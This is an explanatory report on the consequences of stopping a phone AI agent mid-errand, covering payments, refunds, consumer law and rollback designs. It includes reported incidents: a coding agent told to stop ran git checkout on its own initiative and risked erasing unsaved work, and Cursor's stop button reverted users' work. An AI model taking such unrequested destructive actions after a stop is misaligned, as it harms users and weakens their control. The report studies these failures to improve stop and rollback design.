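In the Friday errand, the user asked for the phone to be silent until 9 and then stopped the agent while it was writing to Maya. Whether the sound comes back at 9 depends on how the agent silenced the phone. If it set Android's Do Not Disturb mode to end at 9, the sound comes back without the agent. If it muted the ringer and planned to unmute it at 9, the stop cancelled that step too, and the phone stays silent until somebody turns the ringer back on.

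The pizza order makes it a bigger problem to leave the phone silenced. The order lists the user's number, so the restaurant may call to say it has run out of an ingredient, and the driver may call from outside Maya's building. The payment service may also text to check that the $40 transfer is genuine. By the time the user sees the missed calls, the driver will have gone. *Can You Undo It?* applies its classes to consequences as well as to the visible state, so by its standard silencing the phone is fully reversible only until the user misses an important call.

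The agent shouldn't turn the sound on at every stop, since a user who stopped it because a film was starting still wants the phone silent.

Suppose the agent was texting Maya "Pizza's on its way and I've sent you $40" and was stopped after typing "Pizza's on its way and I've sent you $4". If the agent was using the user's own display, the user can see the fragment and easily delete it. If it was using a virtual window, the fragment disappears from sight when the window closes, but the messaging app may have saved it. The user might open the conversation the next day, add a few words without reading the beginning, and send Maya a message with the wrong amount.

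Finishing the sentence may not help. If the user stopped the agent because they wanted to cancel the pizzas, the complete message would also be wrong, and deleting the draft is safest.

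## Partly completed orders and pending transfers

A user can delete a half-typed text without anyone's help, but an order involves a restaurant, a delivery company and a bank. None of them learns that the user has stopped the agent, so each carries on with its part. The further they get, the less money the user is likely to get back.

### From basket to charge

A food order goes through about seven stages. The sequence varies by app, and many apps get the bank to approve the card before showing the order as placed.

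| Stage | What a stop leaves | Who can cancel | Usual cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Items in the user's basket | The user, by deleting them | None |
| Checkout | A form with an address and perhaps a discount code | The user, by leaving the page | None |
| Order placed | An order waiting for the restaurant | The user, in the app | Usually none |
| Card authorised | Money set aside at the bank | The merchant, by releasing it | None, but the money may be out of reach for days |
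| Accepted by the restaurant | An order the restaurant intends to fill | The user, on the company's terms | Part of the price |
| Being prepared | Food in the oven | The user, on the company's terms | Up to the full price |
| Payment captured | A completed charge | The merchant, by sending a refund | Whatever the merchant does not refund |

Before authorising a card payment, the bank may ask the user to approve it with a code or a fingerprint. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, describes payments timing out at this point because an agent cannot complete the check. A user who has just tapped Stop can normally end the payment by ignoring the bank's request.

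A card authorisation reserves money without moving it. Suppose the two pizzas cost $32. When the agent presses "Place order", the pizza company asks the bank that issued the card whether the card is valid and has $32 available. If the bank approves, it sets the $32 aside so the user can't spend it elsewhere, and the user's banking app shows a pending charge. The pizza company gets the money only when it captures the payment, which means telling the bank to complete the charge. Some merchants capture at once, and others wait until they ship or deliver.

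If the order is not completed before capture, the merchant can release the hold. If the merchant does nothing, the hold expires, often within about a week, depending on the card and the type of business. After capture, the merchant has to send a refund, which is a new payment and can take several days to arrive.

A pending charge is poor evidence of what a stopped agent did. The pizza company's server may have got the bank's approval and then failed to create the order, so the user sees a charge but no pizzas are coming. The charge may also stay on the screen for days after a successful cancellation, and the user may think the cancellation failed.

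### The price of cancelling

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, lets customers cancel at any time before delivery, but the refund shrinks as the order advances. According to DoorDash's *How do I cancel my order?*, the customer generally gets a full refund if the restaurant has not confirmed the order and no courier has the job. The refund is partial if either the restaurant has confirmed or a courier has the job, and there is no refund if both have happened. These terms apply to orders that are not running late, and DoorDash has the final say on every refund. In New Zealand, DoorDash gives no refund once the restaurant has started on the food.

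The period for a full refund can be very short. Some restaurants confirm orders in less than 30 seconds, according to Android Authority, a technology site. Cancelling takes at least five taps in the app, so a user who spends 20 seconds working out what the agent has done may be too late for a full refund.

Once the restaurant has confirmed an order and a courier has been assigned, a user who cancels still pays the full price and doesn't get the food. An agent that cancelled every open order after being stopped would therefore sometimes cancel a dinner that the user had already paid for.

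Stopping the agent after it has booked a ride does not cancel the ride, and the user may owe a fee whether they cancel or do nothing. According to Uber's *Am I charged for canceling?*, a rider may be charged for cancelling after a driver has accepted. In some places the fee depends on how far the driver has driven and how long it took to reach the pickup point. The app shows the exact amount before the rider confirms the cancellation. If the user doesn't cancel, the driver will still arrive and wait seven minutes for UberX, the standard service, or two minutes for a shared ride. The driver then cancels, and the user may owe a no-show fee.

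According to The Rideshare Guy's unofficial guide, *Uber Cancellation Fees*, UberX riders can cancel for free within two minutes of a driver accepting. Uber's terms do not mention this, and the guide lists the no-show wait for UberX as five minutes instead of seven, so it may be out of date. Uber may also charge riders who cancel more than once in a short period and temporarily block them from requesting a ride. A user who repeatedly stops an agent, corrects it and lets it book again could face both penalties.

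### What "pending" means for a transfer

Banks and payment apps use the word "pending" for several different situations, and only some of them leave the sender time to cancel.

| Payment | What "pending" usually means | What the sender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The bank has set the money aside, and the merchant has not captured it | Ask the merchant to release it |
| Scheduled bank transfer | The bank has the instruction and is waiting for the date | Cancel before the bank's deadline |
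| Ordinary bank transfer | The bank has accepted the instruction and is processing it | Ask the bank, which may refuse |
| Instant transfer | The bank is checking the payment, or the recipient has not claimed the money | Cancel if the service offers it |
| Remittance from the US to another country | The transfer company has the money, and the recipient does not | Cancel within 30 minutes |

An instant transfer rarely stays pending for long. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) describes money that arrives within ten seconds, even on a Sunday, and that the sender cannot recall the next day. An agent that takes six seconds per step would complete only one more step in that time. Some payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, are just as final. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase system that lets agents pay websites. It settles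 instantly and gives consumers no right to a reversal.

In the European Union, a transfer can be irrevocable while it is still pending. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the EU's main law on payment services, the payer cannot revoke a payment order once the payer's bank has received it, so receipt by the bank is the commit point.

The payer has more time to cancel a scheduled transfer and can revoke it until the end of the business day before the agreed date. The same deadline applies to direct debits, in which a company collects money from the payer's account. The payer cannot revoke a payment made through the merchant, such as a card payment, after consenting to it. After these limits, the payer can revoke a payment only if the bank agrees, and for direct debits and payments through a merchant, the recipient must agree too. The bank may charge for this if its contract with the customer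 allows it. A merchant can still give a refund.

The right to revoke a payment also ends at consent when a customer uses a payment initiation service, a company that instructs the customer's bank on their behalf. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, cites this rule in an answer about whether customers can cancel such payments. If a phone agent paid through one of these services, the user might lose the right to revoke as soon as they tapped "Approve", before the agent did anything further.

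The EU is preparing new payment rules, but they may not change this. Better Regulation's *Article 66 Irrevocability of a payment order* (2023) reproduces the original proposal, which keeps the wording of the main rule. According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new law by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament had not yet voted on it.

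US law lets the sender cancel one type of transfer, a remittance, which is money that a consumer sends to someone in another country. Under *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the transfer company must cancel if it receives a request within 30 minutes of the payment. The request must identify the sender and the transfer, and the recipient must not have collected the money or had it paid into an account. The company then has three business days to refund the full amount, including its fees. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the 30-minute rule does not cover transfers that the sender schedules at least three business days ahead.

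The 30 minutes start at the time of payment, not when the user taps Stop. Tapping Stop does not count as a request to cancel, because it does not reach the transfer company. The user, or the agent on a new instruction, still has to ask the company to cancel.

### Friday evening, minute by minute

In the Friday errand, the user stopped the agent while it was typing the text to Maya. The agent had already ordered the pizzas, and the $40 transfer was pending. Suppose it placed the order at 7:00 and sent the money at 7:01. The times below are also invented, but the refunds follow DoorDash's US terms.

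| Time | The pizzas ($32) | The $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The agent places the order, and the bank sets $32 aside | Not yet sent |
| 7:01 | The order waits for the restaurant | The agent sends it, and the app shows "pending" |
| 7:02 | **The user taps Stop.** Cancelling now brings a full refund | Still pending |
| 7:03 | The restaurant confirms, so the refund is now partial | Still pending |
| 7:06 | A courier takes the job, so there is no refund | Still pending |
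| 7:31 | The pizzas are on their way | The right to cancel ends, if this is a remittance |
| 7:40 | Maya has the pizzas | Depends on the type of transfer |

The user has one minute to cancel the pizzas for free and four minutes to get any money back. If only the house number is wrong, correcting the address makes more sense than cancelling, since the restaurant and courier can continue with the same order.

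Whether the user can get the $40 back depends on why it is pending. If Maya has not yet claimed it, many payment apps let the sender take it back until she does. If the payment service is holding it for a fraud check, the user may be able to stop it by calling to explain, or by falsely answering that the payment is not genuine. If the transfer was instant and "pending" was only the last status the agent saw, Maya probably has the money, and only she can send it back.

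By 7:02 on Friday evening, the user may already have lost the right to cancel a transfer that the agent scheduled for Monday, even though no money will move for more than two days. The EU's deadline for cancelling is the end of the business day before the agreed date. For a Monday payment that day is Friday, and the bank may have closed its business day before 7:02. The bank could still agree to cancel the transfer after the deadline.

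### When the agent pressed "Pay" and saw no answer

Suppose the user taps Stop a second after the agent presses "Place order". The agent has seen neither a confirmation nor an error message, so the order may or may not have gone through.

After a stop, the confirmation is missing because the agent was no longer looking, so its absence doesn't show whether the payment worked. Suspecting a failed order is more reasonable when a customer has waited a full minute at a frozen screen. If 95 of every 100 such orders normally go through, about 95 of every 100 interrupted at this point will too. A user who immediately orders again will pay twice in nearly all of those cases, a total of $64 for four pizzas.

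Programmers have a standard protection against paying twice, called an idempotency key. It is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request. For the pizza order, it would work like this:

1. Before sending the order, the pizza app creates a random label, such as K81, and saves it.
2. The app sends the order with the label K81.
3. The server finds no earlier order under K81. It records the label, charges the card $32 and stores the result.
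4. The reply gets lost, so the app sends the same order again, still with the label K81.
5. The server finds K81 in its records and returns the stored result without charging the card.

The server charges the card once per label, however many requests carry that label. The method depends on the app reusing the label when it retries and creating a new one for each new order. The server also has to record the label before it charges the card. Otherwise, it could charge the card twice if two copies of the request arrive together.

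An agent working through the screen usually cannot supply the key, because it only taps buttons and the app writes the request. If the agent taps "Place order" twice on the same checkout page, a well-designed app may reuse the key or ignore the second tap. But stopping the agent may close that page. When the user or the agent later refills the basket and checks out, the app creates a new key, say K82. The server then has two valid orders and cannot distinguish a mistaken repeat from a deliberate second order.

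Direct app connections could solve this if the app's developer included a field for the key in the function for placing an order, and the server used the key to prevent duplicate orders. The agent would save the key before calling the function, and could then safely repeat the call with the same key after a stop.

Without a key, the user has to find out whether the first attempt worked before trying again. This matters even more for the $40 transfer than for the pizza order, because a restaurant may notice two identical orders and call, while a payment service may send Maya the $40 twice.

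### What agent payment systems change

AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. It addresses the assumption in payment systems that a person is clicking "buy". Google launched it with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, reports that Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026.

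AP2 is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a second shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket. The user can authorise a purchase in two ways:

- If the user is present, the user sees the final basket and approves it. A stop before that approval leaves the agent with nothing it can pay for.
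- If the user is absent, the user approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs for any basket that fits them. *Agents of Commerce*, describing the first version of AP2, gives the example of running shoes that an agent is to buy as soon as they go on sale, with a top price, a size and a colour.

A stop does not cancel limits that the user has approved in advance. The main specification contains no message for withdrawing a signed mandate. It recommends setting an expiry time that gives the agent only as long as it needs for the task. Until the mandate expires, an agent whose software failed to stop properly, as the frameworks in Khan's tests did, could still make a purchase within the limits.

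A spending cap is harder to exceed under AP2 than when it is only an instruction to an AI model, because the merchant and the payment companies check it in ordinary code and reject any purchase over the limit. A cap may still not prevent a double payment. A $40 limit on each purchase would allow two $32 orders, while a $40 limit on the whole errand would block the second.

AP2 deals with unknown outcomes through signed receipts. The merchant has to return a receipt when it accepts or rejects a basket, and so does the company that processes the payment. Until the agent has a receipt showing a rejection, it must not present another mandate of the type the user approved in advance. If the agent has heard nothing, it has to assume the purchase may have succeeded, which is the right assumption after a stop. The weakness is that AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, even though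 it otherwise treats an AI agent as a potential attacker.

The payment receipt also goes to the company that supplied the payment details, so a record exists even if the agent was stopped before reading its own copy. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules require the order confirmation for an agent's purchase to remain available for at least 120 days.

None of this would have helped on Friday evening. An agent that taps through the pizza app looks like an ordinary customer and uses no mandate. The $40 transfer to Maya falls outside AP2 because the protocol ties each payment to a merchant's checkout, and she is not a merchant.

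### Who bears the loss

Google tells users of screen automation, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", and says this includes unexpected purchases. This statement concerns the user and Google. It does not remove the user's rights against a bank under payment law, which depend on how the agent paid.

US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments if they notify their bank in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the typical limits as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers. But the law can treat a payment as authorised even if the consumer didn't want it.

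A federal rule called Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. As reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, the rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

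That exception could be costly for someone who tapped Stop just too late. The tap withdraws the agent's permission without notifying the bank. If the $40 then goes through, the bank can argue that the transfer was authorised because the bank had received no notice.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception applies to AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) sees little doubt that it does. It argues that someone who lets an AI agent use their payment credentials is responsible for its payments, as they would be for a human helper's. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents banks, considers it unclear how the existing protections apply. Chargeflow had found no CFPB guidance on the point by November 2026.

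The wording gives the doubters some support. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither, although the company that runs it is an organisation. A user whose card details were already saved in the pizza app also never handed them to Google in the usual sense. Even so, users are safer assuming that Goodwin is right, because they knowingly let the agent into an app that could spend their money. FBT Gibbons similarly concludes that a consumer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price may have no claim under Regulation E, since the agent had permission to shop.

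Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, notes that the errors covered by Regulation E include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. A double payment might qualify as incorrect if the bank carried out one instruction twice, but probably not if the agent gave the bank two separate instructions.

Credit cards offer more room for a dispute, though a stop counts for no more. According to Goodwin, a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what others could reasonably believe the agent had, and a pizza company that doesn't know about the stop has no reason to doubt that authority. But the cardholder can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. Such a dispute would help Maya if the pizzas never came, but not if the right ones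 arrived on time.

According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", a company that stores a card and pays through an agent. A phone agent that only taps through a shop's app may not count as such a provider, in which case the ordinary card rules apply. TinyFish, a company newsletter, reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category specifically for agents' purchases.

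The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November but not yet law, may give users more control before a purchase. According to Chargeflow's summary, consumers would choose whether an agent has to confirm every contract, some or none, and could change the setting at any time. The rule would not cover financial services, so it would probably apply to the pizzas but not to the $40.

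If the bank and the merchant owe nothing, the user can still turn to the company that provides the agent. Goodwin regards this part of the law as unsettled, with the outcome depending on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It advises providers to let users withdraw an agent's authority easily and to apply the change before the next transaction. The exact time of the stop could decide the case. If the records show that the user tapped Stop at 7:00:10 and the agent pressed "Place order" at 7:00:12, the agent bought the pizzas after losing permission. If the agent placed the order before the user tapped Stop, it still had permission, and Google's statement about responsibility is much harder to contest.

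## Rolling back what the agent did

After a stop, the user may want the pizzas cancelled, the $40 returned and the sound back on. In a rollback, software does that work. The method comes from database research, where programmers dealt with half-finished tasks long before phone agents existed.

### Sagas

A database normally treats a task as a transaction, meaning either all of the task's changes take effect or none do. To guarantee this, many databases lock the records involved until the task finishes, so nobody else can act on a change that might be undone. Locking works well for a task that takes a fraction of a second, but a long task holds up everybody who needs the same records.

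*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, and letting other people's work run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that was done.

In the usual arrangement, each step *T* has its own compensating action *C*. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the full sequence is

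*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Suppose the agent turned on the phone's location so that the pizza app would work, then ordered a pizza. Cancelling the order may also require location to be on, so the agent should cancel first and then turn location off.

The drawback of splitting the task is that other people can see the result of each short transaction as soon as it finishes, and they may act on it before the saga ends. A compensating action can cancel the pizza order, but the restaurant may already have made the pizzas.

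According to *POLAR* (2026), which presents a system for preventing risky agent actions, two recent projects have adapted sagas to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS records the actions it executes, and a separate undo agent reverts them.

Few agents can roll back what they did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. None of the 435 measured how well an agent reverses its tools' effects after its authority has lapsed, which is roughly the situation when a user stops a phone agent mid-task.

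### Recording the earlier value

An agent can't restore a value it never recorded. If it replaces the default address in the pizza app with Maya's, the old address may disappear from the screen, and the agent's later screenshots won't show it.

*CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, prepares for reversals by dividing every tool into three parts. The first runs immediately before the action and saves whatever a reversal would need. The second carries out the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part has to copy the whole database, since nothing can reconstruct it afterwards. Some tools, such as those that send external mail or make payments, have no third part. *CoAgent* marks these as unrecoverable and delays running them until other agents' work can no longer force a reversal.

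The copy also has to exist before the agent acts. Under the rules in *Can You Undo It?*, an action counts as restorable from a saved copy only if the software has confirmed the save. If the save fails, the software must treat the action as it would without a copy, which may mean asking the user first.

Saving a copy of the current value is harder for an agent that works through the screen, because it may have to open another page to read it. That adds a step or two, and most tasks finish without anyone needing the copy. The agent's maker must also decide how long to keep each copy. *CoAgent* deletes its copies when a session's work becomes final. A phone agent would have to keep them after the user taps Stop, because it needs them to restore the old values.

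### Checking for later changes

A saved value can be out of date by the time the agent restores it. Suppose the phone was set to ring before the task, the agent silenced it, and the user then switched it to vibrate. Restoring the saved value would set the phone back to ring and override the user's latest choice.

To avoid this, the agent should restore a setting's earlier value only if the current value is still the one the agent set. In the example, the agent set the phone to silent and it is now on vibrate, so the agent leaves the setting unchanged.

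The comparison can still miss a change. If the user turned the sound on and then silenced the phone again before a film, *c* equals *a*, although the silence is now the user's own choice. To catch that, the agent would need to know when the setting last changed as well as its current value.

*Can You Undo It?* compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, including cases where someone else had edited the file afterwards. Restoring the whole saved copy without checking for later changes erased the other person's work every time. Restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

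In a related test, an agent created a database table and somebody then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's work deleted the table along with the row, so the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started. An automatic check that compared only the initial and final states would have passed this rollback, even though it had destroyed that person's work.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud software developers, gives the same warning about restoring data to its original state when others may have changed it since. On a phone, that other person is often the user, who keeps using the device while the agent works in its virtual window. Someone else can also edit a shared shopping list or calendar from another phone.

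### How far back to go

A user who stops the agent because of one mistake may be happy with everything it did before that. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, work out how far back an agent should go when the user changes an instruction partway through a task. If the agent keeps the first *k* steps and rolls back the rest, the total cost is

cost(*k*) = compensation(*k*) + wasted work(*k*).

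Both parts grow as *k* gets smaller, because going further back leaves more actions to compensate for and more work to discard. The agent should therefore go back to just before the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot simply be reversed.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. The results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of restarting the whole task, but restarting wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

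On Friday evening, the rule would undo too much. If the user corrects Maya's house number, the earliest conflict is the second of the four jobs, the pizza order. The phone stays on silent, as it should. But the published procedure reverses or compensates for everything after that point, so the agent would also try to take back the $40, which has nothing to do with the house number. An agent that knew the four jobs were independent could cancel only the pizzas.

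The rule also needs a new instruction to compare with the old actions, and a tap on Stop doesn't supply one. The agent can't identify the first conflicting step until the user says what was wrong.

### TaskVM

TaskVM, the prototype by Yang and colleagues that discards outdated actions after a pause, also has a rollback function. For each part of a task, its interface shows the value the agent should set, the facts the agent must not change, and the value the apps currently display. A separate call to the AI model checks the result using new screenshots, so the check doesn't rely on the call that carried out the action.

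TaskVM sorts actions into three categories:

- **Reversible** actions leave nothing behind after a rollback. Examples are ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted and typing a draft.
- **Compensatable** actions have lasting effects that a further action can counterbalance. If the agent sent a mistaken notification, it can send a cancellation.
- **Irreversible** actions include deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement. TaskVM locks these in its interface and doesn't offer to undo them.

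When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM builds a plan from its record of completed actions and carries it out through ordinary taps and typing. For compensatable actions, Yang and colleagues promise only to counteract the intended effect, because cancelling an action may have effects of its own and the app may keep a trace of both the action and its cancellation.

The benchmark compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents that used the same AI model. One chose actions directly from screenshots, and the other wrote a plan first. Each system had 36 tasks in simulated apps, but only some of the trials tested whether it could restore an earlier state.

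| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every check | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Earlier state restored on request | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Average time per task | 9 min 14 s | 4 min 10 s | 3 min 6 s |

The two zeros are weak evidence of how hard rollback is, because the ordinary agents had no restore command. TaskVM's result is more informative because it failed in two of six trials even though it had a purpose-built restore command and ran in simulated apps. In two of the three tasks designed around rollback, none of the systems passed every check.

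TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the extra time any one function took, since the system also has to build its picture of the task and check each result. A user would wait through at least part of that extra time on every errand, including those that never need a rollback.

In a separate stress test, TaskVM passed 17 of 18 harder tasks. The one it failed was a rollback. The compensating action depended on whether a signing window or the confirming gesture came first, and this race blocked it. Yang and colleagues list the defect as still open. They also note that people in their user study chose to roll back even in tasks that did not call for it.

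How often an agent could use exact reversal depends on its tools. *Can You Undo It?* labels 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, 203 of which do more than read information. Only 31 of the 203 are labeled as allowing exact restoration, while 115 are in the class with the least prospect of recovery. The count of 31 may be too high, because when one author reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI's help, including all 31, only 2 had that label afterward.

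### Recovery inside phone apps

Some phone agents already have a function called rollback, but it only helps them find their way back after a wrong tap or an unexpected pop-up.

*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that predicts the next screen before it acts and tries to recover if the result is wrong. The paper's tests distinguish three kinds of recovery. The agent can press Back, Close or Home until it reaches a familiar screen. If that fails, the test can restart the task. On an emulator, a phone simulated on a computer, the software can sometimes restore a saved copy of the whole device.

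Across three sets of long tasks, the agent needed to recover in 12.4% to 18.6% of attempts and resumed successfully in 69.7% to 73.1% of those cases. The success rate includes recoveries that used restored emulator copies as well as navigation, so it may overstate what the agent could do on a real phone. Between 1.8% and 2.7% of all attempts had to start again, and a user with a half-finished order can't do that as cleanly as a test can.

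Kang and colleagues do not claim that the agent can restore an app on a physical phone after an action has effects outside the app, so they excluded purchases and messages from their autonomous tests. The agent saves a screenshot and a description of the screen before every action. These help it work out what went wrong, but they can't restore the app.

*MobileExplorer* (2026) lets an agent try out taps on a live phone. Many screen changes have no exact reverse, so after going back, the agent compares screenshots to see whether it has returned to the right place. If it hasn't, it goes to the home screen and repeats the earlier steps. This is useful for finding a menu again but would be a bad way to recover from a stopped order. Pressing Back after "Place order" may show the basket again even though the order stands, and repeating the earlier steps could place a second order.

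### The Friday errand in reverse

Suppose the agent now rolls back all four parts of the Friday errand, starting with the text. Suppose also that the transfer was instant, so Maya already has the money.

| Leftover | What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half-typed text | Clears the field and puts back any earlier draft | Restores, if the agent saved the earlier draft |
| $40 transfer | Looks for a way to cancel it | Fails, because only Maya can return the money |
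| Pizza order | Cancels it in the app | Compensates, with a refund that depends on the time |
| Silenced phone | Returns the ringer to its saved setting | Restores, if nobody has changed the setting since |

The agent should continue the rollback after the failed transfer so that it can still cancel the pizza order. Microsoft recommends recording progress so that the software can resume after a failure, and designing each step so that repeating it does no harm. Cancelling the same order twice is harmless, but the agent should leave asking Maya for the $40 to the user. Even one request is a new message in the user's name, and a second would not be harmless.

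Strict reverse order could also cost the user money. In the earlier example, the agent is stopped at 7:02 and the restaurant confirms the order at 7:03. Suppose each step of the agent's loop takes 6 seconds, and the agent needs 2 steps to clear the text, 5 to look for a way to cancel the transfer, and 5 to cancel the pizzas. It finishes cancelling the pizzas after 72 seconds, at 7:03:12, which is 12 seconds too late for a full refund. If it starts with the pizzas, it finishes cancelling them at 7:02:30, in time for the full refund.

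According to Microsoft's guide, compensating actions need not run in exact reverse order, and some can run at the same time. The agent needs to keep the order only where one step depends on another. None of the four steps in the Friday errand depends on another, so the agent should start with the most urgent.

A partial rollback can leave a result that nobody wanted. If the agent deletes the draft text but fails to cancel the pizzas, a courier brings Maya a dinner she knows nothing about. Without the rollback, the user would still have had a draft explaining the dinner.

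### The case for automatic rollback

The Friday timings are the best reason to let the agent start the rollback at once. The full refund is available for only a minute, and a user who taps Stop and pockets the phone will miss it. The agent also doesn't have to work out which app to open.

The agent may also have the only record of what needs restoring, such as a location switch or default address that it changed only for the errand. It would have reversed these changes anyway, so rolling them back automatically would finish work that the stop interrupted.

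Database software has long reversed failed transactions without asking anyone to approve each reversal, because half a transaction is useless. A user who thinks of Stop as "forget the whole thing" might expect the same from a phone agent and be surprised when two pizzas it had already ordered still arrive.

But the comparison with databases is weaker than it looks. In a database, compensation usually starts after a step has failed. When a user taps Stop, every completed step may have worked, and the user may want to keep the results.

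### Acting after the user said stop

The main objection to automatic rollback is that the agent starts acting again just after the user told it to stop. It opens apps, presses buttons and perhaps sends messages just when the user has most reason to distrust it. An agent that misread the page when ordering the pizzas may also misread the cancellation page.

Rolling back an agent's edits can put unsaved work at risk. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about agents that write and edit software. In one, a person using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, saw it making edits nobody had requested and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then ran the command git checkout to revert the files without checking whether they contained unsaved work.

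Git keeps saved versions of a project, and this use of the command replaces the current files with an earlier version. That could erase anything the person had written since the last save, along with the agent's edits. The agent had not compared its own last version with the current one. Only the person who reported the incident has described it, and a single incident can't show how often this happens. It also involved a typed word, which an AI model can interpret as a request to clean up. A button that ends the agent's loop would not give the model a chance to do that.

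Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a similar problem with an actual stop button in autumn 2025. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, one user described repeatedly stopping the agent to check something and losing everything it had done since the last request, sometimes half an hour's work. Sometimes the user noticed only several requests later, when old bugs came back, and could no longer tell which changes had been lost. A Cursor employee agreed that this was a real problem.

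In *Stopping agent reverts changes*, another Cursor user described files returning to an older state while the list of changes on the screen still showed the new content. The user wrote, "Stopping shouldn't do anything other than stop the agent." In *When stopped during file edit, all chat changes get rejected*, a user who had lost manual edits as well as the agent's instead wanted Stop to undo only the last, interrupted edit.

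Most phone errands produce less worth keeping than half an hour of programming does. Still, a user who stops the agent because it is about to add the wrong brand of milk would not want it to remove the 30 groceries already in the basket. Automatic rollback could also cancel a dinner when it is too late to get a refund.

A user who sees the agent reopen the pizza app during a rollback will probably tap Stop again. If the second tap halts the rollback, only some of the agent's actions will have been undone. If it doesn't, the agent will keep operating the phone after the user has told it to stop.

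Some of the safeguards that make stops work would also block an automatic rollback. Khan's gate refuses every action from a cancelled run, including an attempt to cancel the order. On Android, the agent cannot tap anything after its screen automation session ends. To roll back, its maker would have to either start a new session or keep the old one open after the user pressed Stop, which would weaken the guarantee that a stop is supposed to give.

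### A rollback the user approves

The usual response is to separate stopping from rolling back. Stop ends the agent's work, and the agent then offers a rollback, which begins only if the user approves it. The Cursor user who lost half an hour's work pointed out that the editor already had a separate rollback button.

Before rolling back, TaskVM shows a preview dialog that lists the completed steps it would restore or replay and marks the effects it can't compensate. For the Friday errand, the preview might list deleting the draft, cancelling the pizzas for a full refund and turning the sound back on, and show that the $40 has already reached Maya. The user could then approve the pizza cancellation and leave the phone silent.

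A preview has to be specific. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a restore that deleted files, and asks for a confirmation screen that compares the current content with what the restore would bring back. In *Pattern 9C*, part of its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft describes the related mistake of leaving users unsure which of the system's outputs a correction applies to. A button labelled "Undo" after a four-part errand would have this fault, since users couldn't tell which parts it would reverse.

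Users should get a separate choice for each of the four leftovers, rather than a single button, because undoing each one has different consequences. Microsoft makes a similar point with the example of a trip in which the flights are booked but the hotel is full. The customer may prefer another hotel to cancelling the flights, so the customer should decide. Microsoft's guide does allow software to start undoing steps automatically in clear, low-risk cases. Turning location back off might qualify if the agent turned it on and nobody has changed it since, but cancelling dinner would not.

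Approval takes time, though less than one might expect from the case for automatic rollback. If the user spends 20 seconds reading the preview and the agent starts with the pizzas, it finishes cancelling them at 7:02:50, still in time for a full refund. A user who takes more than 30 seconds to decide will get only part of the money back.

The preview can therefore become wrong while the user is reading it. An agent that promised a full refund at 7:02 should recheck the price before confirming the cancellation, and ask the user again if it has changed. It should also repeat its check for later changes, since the user may have turned the sound on in the meantime.

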